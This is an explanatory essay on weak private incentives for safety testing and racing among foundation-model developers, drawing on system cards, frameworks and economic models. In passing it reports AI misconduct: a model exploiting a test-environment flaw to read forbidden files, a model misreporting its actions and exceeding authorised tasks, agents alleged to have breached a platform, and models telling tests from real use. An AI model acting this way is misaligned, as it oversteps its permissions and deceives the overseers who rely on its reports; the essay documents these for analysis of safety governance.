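# Why weak private incentives for safety testing may lead firms to rush foundation-model releases

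## What is checked before a foundation model is released

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other people can adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the base for many products. The firm that trains and releases a model is its developer; OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest. An organisation that uses the model in its work, such as a hospital, a carmaker or an army, is a deployer. Release means making the model available to people outside the developer, through a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

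Before releasing a foundation model, developers test whether and how it can cause harm. They pay for this safety testing and the resulting delay, but much of the harm from a missed defect falls on deployers and the public. Developers therefore have a reason to test less than the public would want, and a rival close behind gives them a reason to hurry.

### From training to the hospital

A hospital might want software to draft discharge letters, the summaries that patients take home. A software company sells such a product, which it built on a developer's foundation model. There are seven checks between the training data and the release of that model.

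| Check | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Data review | Staff clean and filter the training data | Developer |
| Capability tests | Set tasks measure what the model can do, including dangerous things | Developer |
| Red-teaming | Testers attack the model to provoke harm | Developer's staff, hired workers, outside specialists |
| Outside evaluation | Independent groups run their own tests | Research organisations, government institutes |
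| Repair | Engineers retrain the model or put filters around it | Developer |
| Retest | Testers repeat the checks on the changed model | Developer, sometimes outside evaluators |
| Sign-off | Executives weigh the remaining risk and decide | Developer's leadership |

A release from September 2026 illustrates most of these checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. A system card is a developer's published report of a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic trained the model on a proprietary mix of web pages, other datasets and text from other models, and removed duplicates and filtered the material.

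Anthropic runs its capability tests on snapshots of a model taken during training and on a version without safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. OpenAI does much the same. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, every covered model goes through automated tests with warning scores that staff set in advance. If the results leave doubt, the company can order a slower study, such as a laboratory trial. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Anthropic concluded from its tests that its new model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released the general version with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

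Red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the model they are testing, which a fixed test cannot do. But their results vary with the make-up of the team, the number of attempts and the tools available, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A red team's failure to find problems therefore does not show that the risk is low.

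Anthropic ran most of the September tests itself. Outside evaluators also tested several versions of the model, and their findings informed the launch decision. One outside partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Governments also test models, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

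Developers can fix a problem found in testing by changing the model itself or by adding safeguards around it. The two Claude versions have identical weights, but the general version adds filters that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The filters don't remove the model's ability to do these tasks, so retesting has to cover the filters as well. A late change can make a model fail a test it passed earlier, so it matters that Anthropic reports most results from the final snapshot.

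The developer's staff may use the model long before the hospital sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes a stage of internal deployment between research and release. After release, the software company adapts the model to discharge letters and the hospital decides whether to switch the product on. Both steps create conditions in which the developer may never have tested the model.

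The developer pays for almost all of these checks. Safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, and the company said it would not pass the cost directly to customers. Taxpayers fund government institutes. It is less clear who pays private evaluators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, states that the company "may" seek outside experts but does not specify who pays them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* bars teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies from formally reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

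### Who can stop a release

Executives make the final decision at both companies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without them. The board may reverse leadership's decisions, and OpenAI (2025) has stated that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), however, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

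Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, need to approve it only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already pose the risk. The Trust can also request an outside review, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI confirms the facts, announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

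Outside evaluators can inform these decisions but cannot veto them. Their access is growing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work with its internal models and systems. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they are not a required check before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of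 the four groups seem free to talk to employees, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Developers sometimes withhold a model because of their own test results. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after testing it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote that the model misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. However, OpenAI itself set the standard that the model failed. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

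### What a buyer can see

The hospital in the example can read the system card. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long and includes two health benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). But the developer chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what to publish. It also keeps private much of what it knows about the data it used and the problems that came up during development. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example to protect security or trade secrets, but it can also hide bad practice.

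Good benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model is safe in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, as a software company might for a product aimed at patients. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

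Buyers such as hospitals can test the finished product, but they cannot repeat the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Independent review only partly makes up for this. Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may stay private. Without such a request, its policy requires a review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the "highly capable" threshold a very high bar.

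Buyers reward only what they can observe. If a hospital cannot tell a carefully tested model from a rushed one, it will not pay more for the tested one, so the developer has little financial incentive to do the extra work.

### One model, many products

Bommasani and colleagues use the word homogenisation for the growing reliance of many products on the same few models. An improvement to a model can reach every product built on it at once, and so can a defect. For example, if the model sometimes drops the decimal point from a drug dose, the discharge-letter software, a pharmacy's chatbot and an insurer's claims tool may all state the wrong dose, even if the three companies have no dealings with one another.

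Buying from a different software company may not help, since that company may use the same model. Bengio and colleagues add that models from separate developers can also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Fixing a model after release is also harder because it disrupts everyone who has come to depend on it.

Testing for a defect of this kind usually costs least when the developer does it. One test by the developer protects every deployer, whereas hundreds of hospitals would each have to pay to find the same fault. Yet the developer's loss may not grow with the number of people the fault affects.

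### Why harm to others weakens the incentive

A café owner has to decide whether to spend $10 gritting an icy pavement. Without grit, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a passer-by falls and suffers $5,000 of harm, an average of $50. The owner expects to pay a tenth of that, or $5, perhaps through a legal claim or lost custom. The other $45 is external harm, meaning harm that the person making the choice does not pay for. Gritting would leave everyone together $40 better off, but the owner's private incentive, meaning what the owner personally gains or loses from the choice, is to save the $10.

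Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI under the heading of market failure, meaning that a product's price doesn't reflect all the harm it does to society. Firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. The discharge letters could cause all three kinds. Slightly poor advice might harm thousands of patients, each too little to complain. A letter that omits a follow-up scan might cause harm two years later, long after the developer has replaced the model. If a patient sues, responsibility could be difficult to trace because the doctor signed the letter, the software company wrote the instructions and the developer trained the model. It is uncertain whether current law can settle who is responsible.

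When someone uses a model to make intimate images of people without their consent, for example, the victims suffer the psychological and social harm, and none of it appears in the developer's accounts. Competition also discourages testing, since a firm that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one.

The incentive to test is therefore weaker for some defects than for others. If a model deletes a paying customer's files, the harm is sudden, visible and easy to trace, and the developer will hear about it the same day. Testing is more likely to fall short when the person harmed is not the customer.

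Bengio and colleagues say only that companies "may" lack sufficient incentive, and they do not estimate the shortfall. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant made a stronger claim, writing that private profits and socialised harms push all developers to underinvest in safety. That is one person's opinion, and it goes further than the evidence Bengio and colleagues assembled.

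### Weak incentives, too little testing and actual harm

Three claims about AI developers each need separate evidence: that they have weak incentives to test, that they test too little, and that people come to harm as a result. Critics often treat these as a single claim.

The strength of a developer's incentive to test depends on who gains from an early release and who bears the losses when something goes wrong. That incentive can be weak even for a developer that tests thoroughly for other reasons, such as its reputation, its staff's convictions or the law. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can give up a planned launch, but not that the company would have borne all the losses if the release had caused harm.

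Showing that a firm tests too little requires a standard for how much testing is enough. An economist would say that another week of testing is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, to anyone, exceeds the cost of that week. Outsiders rarely know either amount, so a short test is a warning sign but proves little until someone estimates what a longer one would have caught.

A barely tested model may cause no harm, either because it has no serious defect or because a doctor corrects its draft letter before the patient reads it. Tests also miss some defects, so even a heavily tested model can injure someone. To blame an injury on thin testing, an investigator has to find the defect, show that it caused the injury, and show that a feasible test would have revealed it in time for a repair.

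California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The attorney general also alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control", including a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Even if the state proves both claims, it would still have to connect them to show that rushed testing caused the harm. That connection is even harder to establish outside court, because developers and deployers report few incidents in a form that others can study.

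## Choosing how long to test when there is no rival

Even a developer with no competitor may release a model too early, because it pays for only part of the harm the model causes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a single firm's choice of when to release as a baseline, then adds a second firm.

The developer has two periods in which to sell a new foundation model. It can release at once, test during the first period and release in the second, or never release. The model is unsafe with probability λ. If it is safe, it earns the developer 1 in each period on sale and gives users a benefit of C beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, it does harm D in the period of its release, and the developer pays L of that harm. The developer then withdraws the model and the harm stops. A one-period test detects an unsafe model with probability β and never flags a safe one.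 The second period has weight δ relative to the first.

| Choice | Developer's average payoff | Society's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL | (1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD |
| Test, then release if the test finds nothing | δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L] | δ[(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λ(1 − β)D] |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Society's payoff includes the developer's payoff. It does not include L, because a payment from the developer to a victim transfers money without changing the total harm.

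### One decision in numbers

Suppose the model has a one in five chance of being unsafe (λ = 0.2). Users gain as much from a safe model as the developer does (C = 1), and an unsafe one does harm worth ten periods of profit (D = 10). The test is perfect (β = 1) and the two periods count equally (δ = 1). The developer would pay for a tenth of the harm, so L = 1.

If the developer releases now, it has a four in five chance of earning 1 twice and a one in five chance of paying 1, so its expected payoff is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. If it waits, it earns 1 only once, and only if the model is safe, so its expected payoff is 0.8. It therefore releases now.

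For society, releasing now has a four in five chance of gaining 2 in each of the two periods and a one in five chance of losing 10. The expected value is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, compared with 1.6 from waiting. On average, releasing early earns the developer an extra 0.6 and leaves everyone else 1.0 worse off.

| | Release now | Test first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, if L = 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | Release now |
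| Developer, if L = 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Test first |
| Society | 1.2 | 1.6 | Test first |

If the developer has to pay half of the harm (L = 5) and the model and test stay the same, its payoff from releasing now falls to 0.6, so it waits. With L = 1, even a perfect test saves the developer only 0.2 in expected payments and costs it 0.8 in lost profit.

### Why the right charge is below the full harm

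In this example, any L above 4 makes the developer wait, but that threshold depends on the risk and the quality of the test. Choi and colleagues found that a charge of L = D/(1 + C) works whatever the risk and test quality.

This works because substituting (1 + C)L for D makes each of society's payoffs equal to the developer's payoff multiplied by 1 + C. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best, so the developer and society always make the same choice. In the example, the formula gives L = 10/2 = 5, and society's payoffs of 1.2 and 1.6 are twice the developer's 0.6 and 0.8.

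The developer should pay for only part of the harm because it collects only part of the benefit. If it bore the full harm but kept only half of the gain, it would be too cautious. For a safer model, with λ = 0.1, society gets 2.6 from releasing it now and 1.8 from waiting. A developer that must pay the full 10 gets 0.8 from releasing and 0.9 from waiting, so it waits, and society loses 0.8. With L = 5, the developer gets 1.3 from releasing, so it releases.

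Weak liability alone therefore does not prove that a developer will release too early. It will do so when the ratio of total harm to its own payment for that harm exceeds the ratio of total benefit to its own profit. With L = 1, those ratios are ten and two. A developer that already pays for much of the harm, and whose customers gain far more than they pay, could instead test for too long. If it could charge users everything the model is worth to them, C would be zero and it should pay for all the harm. Real developers' payments depend on the courts, which do not set damages by this formula.

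### When the test is poor

Real tests miss some unsafe models. With L = 5, waiting still costs the developer 0.8 in lost first-period profit. It saves the expected payments that the test prevents, λβL, which equals β with these numbers. Since β is the share of unsafe models the test catches, waiting is worthwhile only if that share exceeds 80 per cent. Society has the same threshold because L = 5 aligns the developer's incentives with society's. If the test catches half, the developer gets 0.6 from releasing now and only 0.3 from waiting, because waiting gives up a whole period of sales while half of the unsafe models still pass the test and cause harm a period later.

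The table applies the equations to other levels of risk, with L = 5 and δ = 1.

| Share of unsafe models the test catches | Release now if λ is below | Test first if λ is between | Never release if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 and 1 | (no limit) |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.29 | (no range) | 0.29 |

As the test gets worse, the range of risk levels at which it is worth running shrinks and then disappears. Choi and colleagues find that this happens at β = δ/(1 + δ), which is one half when the periods count equally. Below that cut-off, both the developer and society would release a low-risk model at once and shelve a high-risk one without waiting for the test.

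A long testing period is therefore poor evidence of care unless the tests could have caught the dangerous defects. Choi and colleagues treat the quality of the test as fixed, but a developer can spend money to improve it. A developer that pays for little of the harm has no reason to spend that money. With L = 1, it releases immediately even if the test is perfect, while society's best payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.6 if the test catches all unsafe models instead of half.

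### Learning from real use

If tests catch little, releasing the model may be the better experiment, since users will find its faults and the developer can respond. OpenAI has long made this argument. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's policy of "iterative deployment", releasing a series of steadily more capable models and learning from each, and states that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Sam Altman said more bluntly in a 2025 interview that the only way to address risks that are hard to imagine in advance is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

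Tests designed around the misuse OpenAI expected of GPT-3, an early language model, would have missed much of the misuse that occurred. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the company's two years of selling access to the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products. It had also capped the length of the model's answers to make misleading articles harder to write, but a pilot study later showed that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking.

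OpenAI earns money from releasing models, so it has an interest in this argument, but an economist's analysis also supports it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, found that faster adoption is generally better when regulators learn about harms from real-world use, because the harms surface sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached the more cautious conclusion that society should adopt slowly at first and speed up later. The main difference is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume society learns about the risk simply by waiting, while in Gans's analysis somebody has to use the technology first.

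Gans's case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption, and Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can withdraw an unsafe model after one period. If it can't, and the harm repeats in the second period, society's payoff from releasing now in the example drops from 1.2 to −0.8. Society would then prefer to wait for any test that catches more than 20 per cent of unsafe models, rather than more than 80 per cent as before. A developer with L = 1 would still release at once, because its payoff is 1.2 from releasing and 0.8 from waiting.

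Whether a real release is reversible depends on its form. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as a patient taking the wrong dose. OpenAI says the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even relative to their benefits, and that it would probably test those models in secure settings and might limit them to trusted users.

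In the analysis by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can learn from use without a full release by offering the model to a limited group. The chance of learning something rises with the size of the group, quickly at first and then more slowly, until learning is certain. Beyond that point, extra users add risk but no information. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example.

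OpenAI's recent experience also favours starting small. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Limited internal use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a model. This is good evidence for learning from use, but the users were a small, monitored group inside the company.

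Data from past releases can also improve tests of the next model. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took real conversations with older models, removed the final answer and had the new model write its own. They used about 1.3 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, to predict how often each new model would misbehave in 20 specific ways. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15. The method predicted large changes in behaviour better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Models also rated the replayed conversations as test-like about as often as real ones, so the test was hard for them to detect.

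The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. It would probably miss a drug-dose error that appears once in a million messages, but a model that sends a billion messages would make that error a thousand times. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model. The method mostly benefits the developer that holds the data. When the researchers used a public collection of conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

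### Safety work that customers pay for

Developers do some safety work because it makes a better product, and Guerreiro and colleagues show how this raises the price they can charge. Suppose a customer values a product at $100 a month but expects it to cause them $20 of harm, perhaps through bad advice, so they will pay only $80. A developer that removes the harm can charge $100, which gives it a reason to do the work. If the customer does not foresee the harm, they pay $100 either way and that reason disappears. The same happens when the harm falls on a stranger.

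Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the best-known safety techniques, paid off in this way. It trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI said that its original motive was long-term safety research, but that customers overwhelmingly preferred the result. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the technique key to the early AI assistants. He separates two aims. One is getting a model to pursue the user's goal, which he describes as extremely relevant in practice. The other is getting it to hold to good principles in unfamiliar situations, even when it believes nobody is watching. Customers see the first every day, but they may never encounter a situation that shows whether the second has succeeded.

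OpenAI conceded in 2022 that safety and profit "will not always" go together. More powerful systems may take longer to evaluate, and the delay means giving up immediate profit. A customer may also benefit from something that harms others. OpenAI's example was fully automated copywriting, which helps the people who publish the text but could degrade the information everyone else relies on.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for this pattern in what developers publish. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. They then considered whether each line of research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Thirty-one papers were about improving human feedback. Only three covered the areas that they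 thought companies had little reason to take up:

- building models that deliberately misbehave, to see whether safety techniques work on them (one paper)
- designing systems to be safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs of how they will behave (two papers)
- preventing harm from interactions between AI systems (none)

The count fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Companies keep some safety research private, and a paper can represent a week's work or a year's. Delaney and colleagues also left out the convictions of staff and founders, which may lead a company to do more than its commercial interests require. Commercial interests also don't explain everything in the count. The second-largest group, with 19 papers, was about working out what happens inside a model, which customers would less obviously pay for.

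### When the developer and the regulator disagree

The charge L = D/(1 + C) works only if the developer and society agree on the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues study the case where they disagree, assuming that developers are more optimistic than the public and that a regulator cannot observe a developer's beliefs.

Their equations differ from those of Choi and colleagues, but the earlier example shows the problem. Suppose society puts the risk at 0.2 and the developer puts it at 0.1. With L = 5, the developer expects 1.3 from releasing now and 0.9 from waiting, so it releases, although society would rather it waited. The regulator would have to raise L above 9 to make the developer wait. If the developer puts the risk at 0.01, L would have to exceed 99. A developer that sees no risk will ignore any penalty because it never expects to pay.

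Charging the developer in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, avoids part of this problem. But the right charge still depends on the developer's beliefs, which the developer has a reason to misstate. Pessimists pay less under this scheme, so an optimist would pretend to be worried. The regulator can set one tax for all developers based on the average, but it will be wrong for most of them. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should instead control the size of the trial and then use the results to decide on wider release.

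In this analysis, an optimistic developer that chooses to run a trial will include more people than society would want, because it underestimates the harm to them and expects more profit from what it learns.

Experts do disagree about how dangerous AI is. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, who considers such fears overblown. It is less clear that developers are always the optimists. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that the moment "calls for extreme caution" and that he was concerned nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. But a developer can worry about AI in general and still be confident that a particular release is safe, and the release date depends on the developer's view of that release.

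Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the developer is right that the risk in the example is 0.1, forcing it to wait leaves society worse off by 0.8. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause.

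## Choosing when to release with a rival close behind

A charge that makes a lone developer wait may not be enough once it has a rival. In the single-firm example, a developer that paid L = 5 for an unsafe model tested before releasing, as society would want. Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. For some values, the result is a race to the bottom in which both firms release immediately, although both would earn more if both waited.

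As before, each model has a one in five chance of being unsafe, a safe model earns 1 in each period, the test is perfect, and the two periods count equally. Firms that sell in the same period split the market, so each earns half the profit and pays half the charge. A firm whose model proves unsafe leaves the market, and a safe rival then has it to itself.

A close rival adds two parameters to the release decision. The first, k, is the share of the later market that a firm keeps if it releases one period before its rival and both models are safe. The firm's first-mover advantage is the amount by which k exceeds one half. The second, ρ, measures how closely the two models' risks are linked. At ρ = 0 the risks are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the models are either both safe or both unsafe.

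### Two firms in numbers

Suppose k = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5. The chance that both models are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), or 72 per cent. There is an 8 per cent chance that only the first firm's model is safe, the same chance that only the second firm's is, and a 12 per cent chance that neither is. Each firm's expected payoff follows from these chances:

- If both wait, each earns 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.44.
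- If both release now, each earns 0.72 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.08 × (0.5 + 1) − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.34.
- If one releases alone, it earns 0.72 × (1 + 0.8) + 0.08 × (1 + 1) − 0.2 × 5 = 0.456.
- The rival that waited earns 0.72 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.224.

| A firm's payoff | If its rival waits | If its rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and test | 0.44 | 0.224 |
| Release now | 0.456 | 0.34 |

Releasing now is better in both columns, so each firm does it whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 0.34 when they could have had 0.44, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Society's payoff also falls, from 1.76 to 1.36.

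The two reasons for releasing differ greatly in size. A firm gains only 0.016 by releasing before a rival that waits, but loses 0.116 by waiting while the rival releases. The early release itself loses money because the expected charge exceeds the expected first-period profit, and two firms that release together share that loss.

Rivalry changes nothing if the charge is very low. With L = 1, an untested release makes money from the start, so both firms would release immediately even if they could agree on a date. Ending the race would not help because the problem is the weak charge. With L = 5, the charge is right for a single developer, but the race undoes its effect. A charge above about 6.2 would make both firms wait here, but it would also make a developer without a rival too cautious about some fairly safe models.

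### When the head start is smaller

Only the payoffs from moving alone depend on k, because neither firm has a head start when both do the same thing.

| First mover's later share (k) | Lone early firm | Its rival | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.456 | 0.224 | Both release now |
| 0.7 | 0.384 | 0.296 | Both release now, or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.368 | Both wait |

At k = 0.7, a firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Waiting earns it 0.44 instead of 0.384 if the rival waits, and releasing earns it 0.34 instead of 0.296 if the rival releases. So whether both firms wait or both release, neither gains by switching alone. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release a race driven by "fear of missing out". A firm waits only if it puts the chance that its rival will wait above 44 per cent.

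At k = 0.6, waiting is best whatever the rival does. Firms don't race when the share is below about 0.64, and they always race when it is above about 0.78.

At 0.7, a mutual promise to wait could stop a race between two firms, because neither has a reason to break it if each believes the other. At 0.8, each firm would gain by breaking the promise, so it needs enforcement.

Part of k may reflect safety itself, since customers may prefer an early model that is still on sale after a period of real use. Choi and colleagues accept this reading. They leave out other factors that could matter, including price competition and the firms' own spending on safety. They also assume that the two firms are identical, whereas real developers differ in how much they care about safety.

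### Why similar models make the race more likely

A head start helps a firm only if its rival's model is safe as well. If the rival's model fails its test, the early firm has the whole second-period market even without the head start. The more closely the two models' risks are linked, the more often both models are safe and the firms must compete for the second-period market.

If the risks in the example were unrelated, the chance that both models are safe would fall from 72 to 64 per cent. With k still at 0.8, a firm would then earn 0.472 from jumping ahead and 0.48 from waiting with its rival, so both could keep waiting. Once ρ rises above about 0.17, a firm earns more by jumping ahead, and the two are certain to race.

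Developers that train similar models on similar data are therefore more likely to race, and the same defect may also appear in many of their products. The effect on racing is clearest when tests are good, because when tests are poor, similarity also gives a firm a reason to delay release.

### Waiting for the rival to take the risk

A firm whose model closely resembles its rival's can learn from the rival's release. If the rival's model causes harm, the firm shelves its own. If no harm occurs, the firm releases its model one period later, with much less reason to fear that it will cause harm.

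Suppose the two models share exactly the same risk (ρ = 1), the test catches 85 per cent of unsafe models, and the first mover keeps only 55 per cent of the later market. The other values stay the same.

| A firm's payoff | If its rival waits | If its rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Release now | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Both firms wait, and together they earn 0.52. If one had released, they would have earned 0.60 together, and society would also have been better off. The release would have shown both firms whether their shared design was safe, whereas each firm's own test can miss the defect. But the firm that released would have taken the risk, and its rival would have received most of the benefit.

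Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. If the test in this example caught 80 per cent instead of 85, one firm would release and the other would watch, though each would prefer to be the one watching.

The danger of the models partly determines which problem arises. In the version of the analysis where the charge equals one period's profit, the market moves from possible races to possible insufficient entry as risk rises. Above a risk of about 73 per cent, neither firm releases early, and competition makes no difference. Races are therefore mostly a danger for models that seem fairly likely to be safe, and the firms most tempted to rush can honestly say that they expect no harm.

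### Earlier models of races

Around 1980, several economists modelled firms racing for a patent. They mainly asked how much the firms would spend on research, how fast they would go and how much risk they would take. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, note that many of these models assume the winner takes everything.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) applied the idea to AI safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, which is partly luck, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

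A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability is spread evenly between 0 and μ, so when μ is low, cutting corners affects who wins more than skill does.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ = 1, two teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams with an enmity of one half, both take every precaution and the risk disappears.

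Information about capability can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, whether each team learns only its own capability or every team's. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because adding teams then makes a weak, reckless one less likely to win.

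In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners even though a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for its rivals. Similarly, the firms in Choi and colleagues' model race even when L is set at the level that would be right for one firm. Making developers bear the harm they cause may therefore be necessary but not enough.

The older model is also more extreme, with one prize, one moment of success and no way to withdraw a dangerous system. Firms in it cannot learn from a rival's release, so they have no reason to wait for one. Foundation models come out every few months and several firms sell them at once, which is closer to the two-firm example. The prize for being first is then a share of the market, and its size has to be estimated from data.

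### Does releasing first pay?

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why releasing before a rival might benefit a developer, beginning with user data. Each prompt, correction and complaint from a user can help the developer improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. Rare requests are especially valuable because a developer can hardly predict them. User data matters more if good public text is running out.

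Switching is also difficult. An assistant that has learned someone's habits, contacts and ways of working is hard to replace, and a company that has built its software around one model has to retest everything if it changes supplier. The hospital would have to do this with its discharge-letter software.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue for a third mechanism, in which a lab uses its better internal models to build the next model faster and so pulls further ahead. This may be the strongest source of a lasting lead, but a developer can use its best model this way without releasing it, so the mechanism explains a race in research better than a race to release.

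Economies of scale may have a similar effect. Training a leading model costs much more than running it, which favours firms with many customers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier draft by Korinek and Vipra (2024), cites estimates of $100 million for training GPT-4 and $630 million for Google DeepMind's first Gemini. If costs grow faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer developers, which gives firms a reason to secure their place early.

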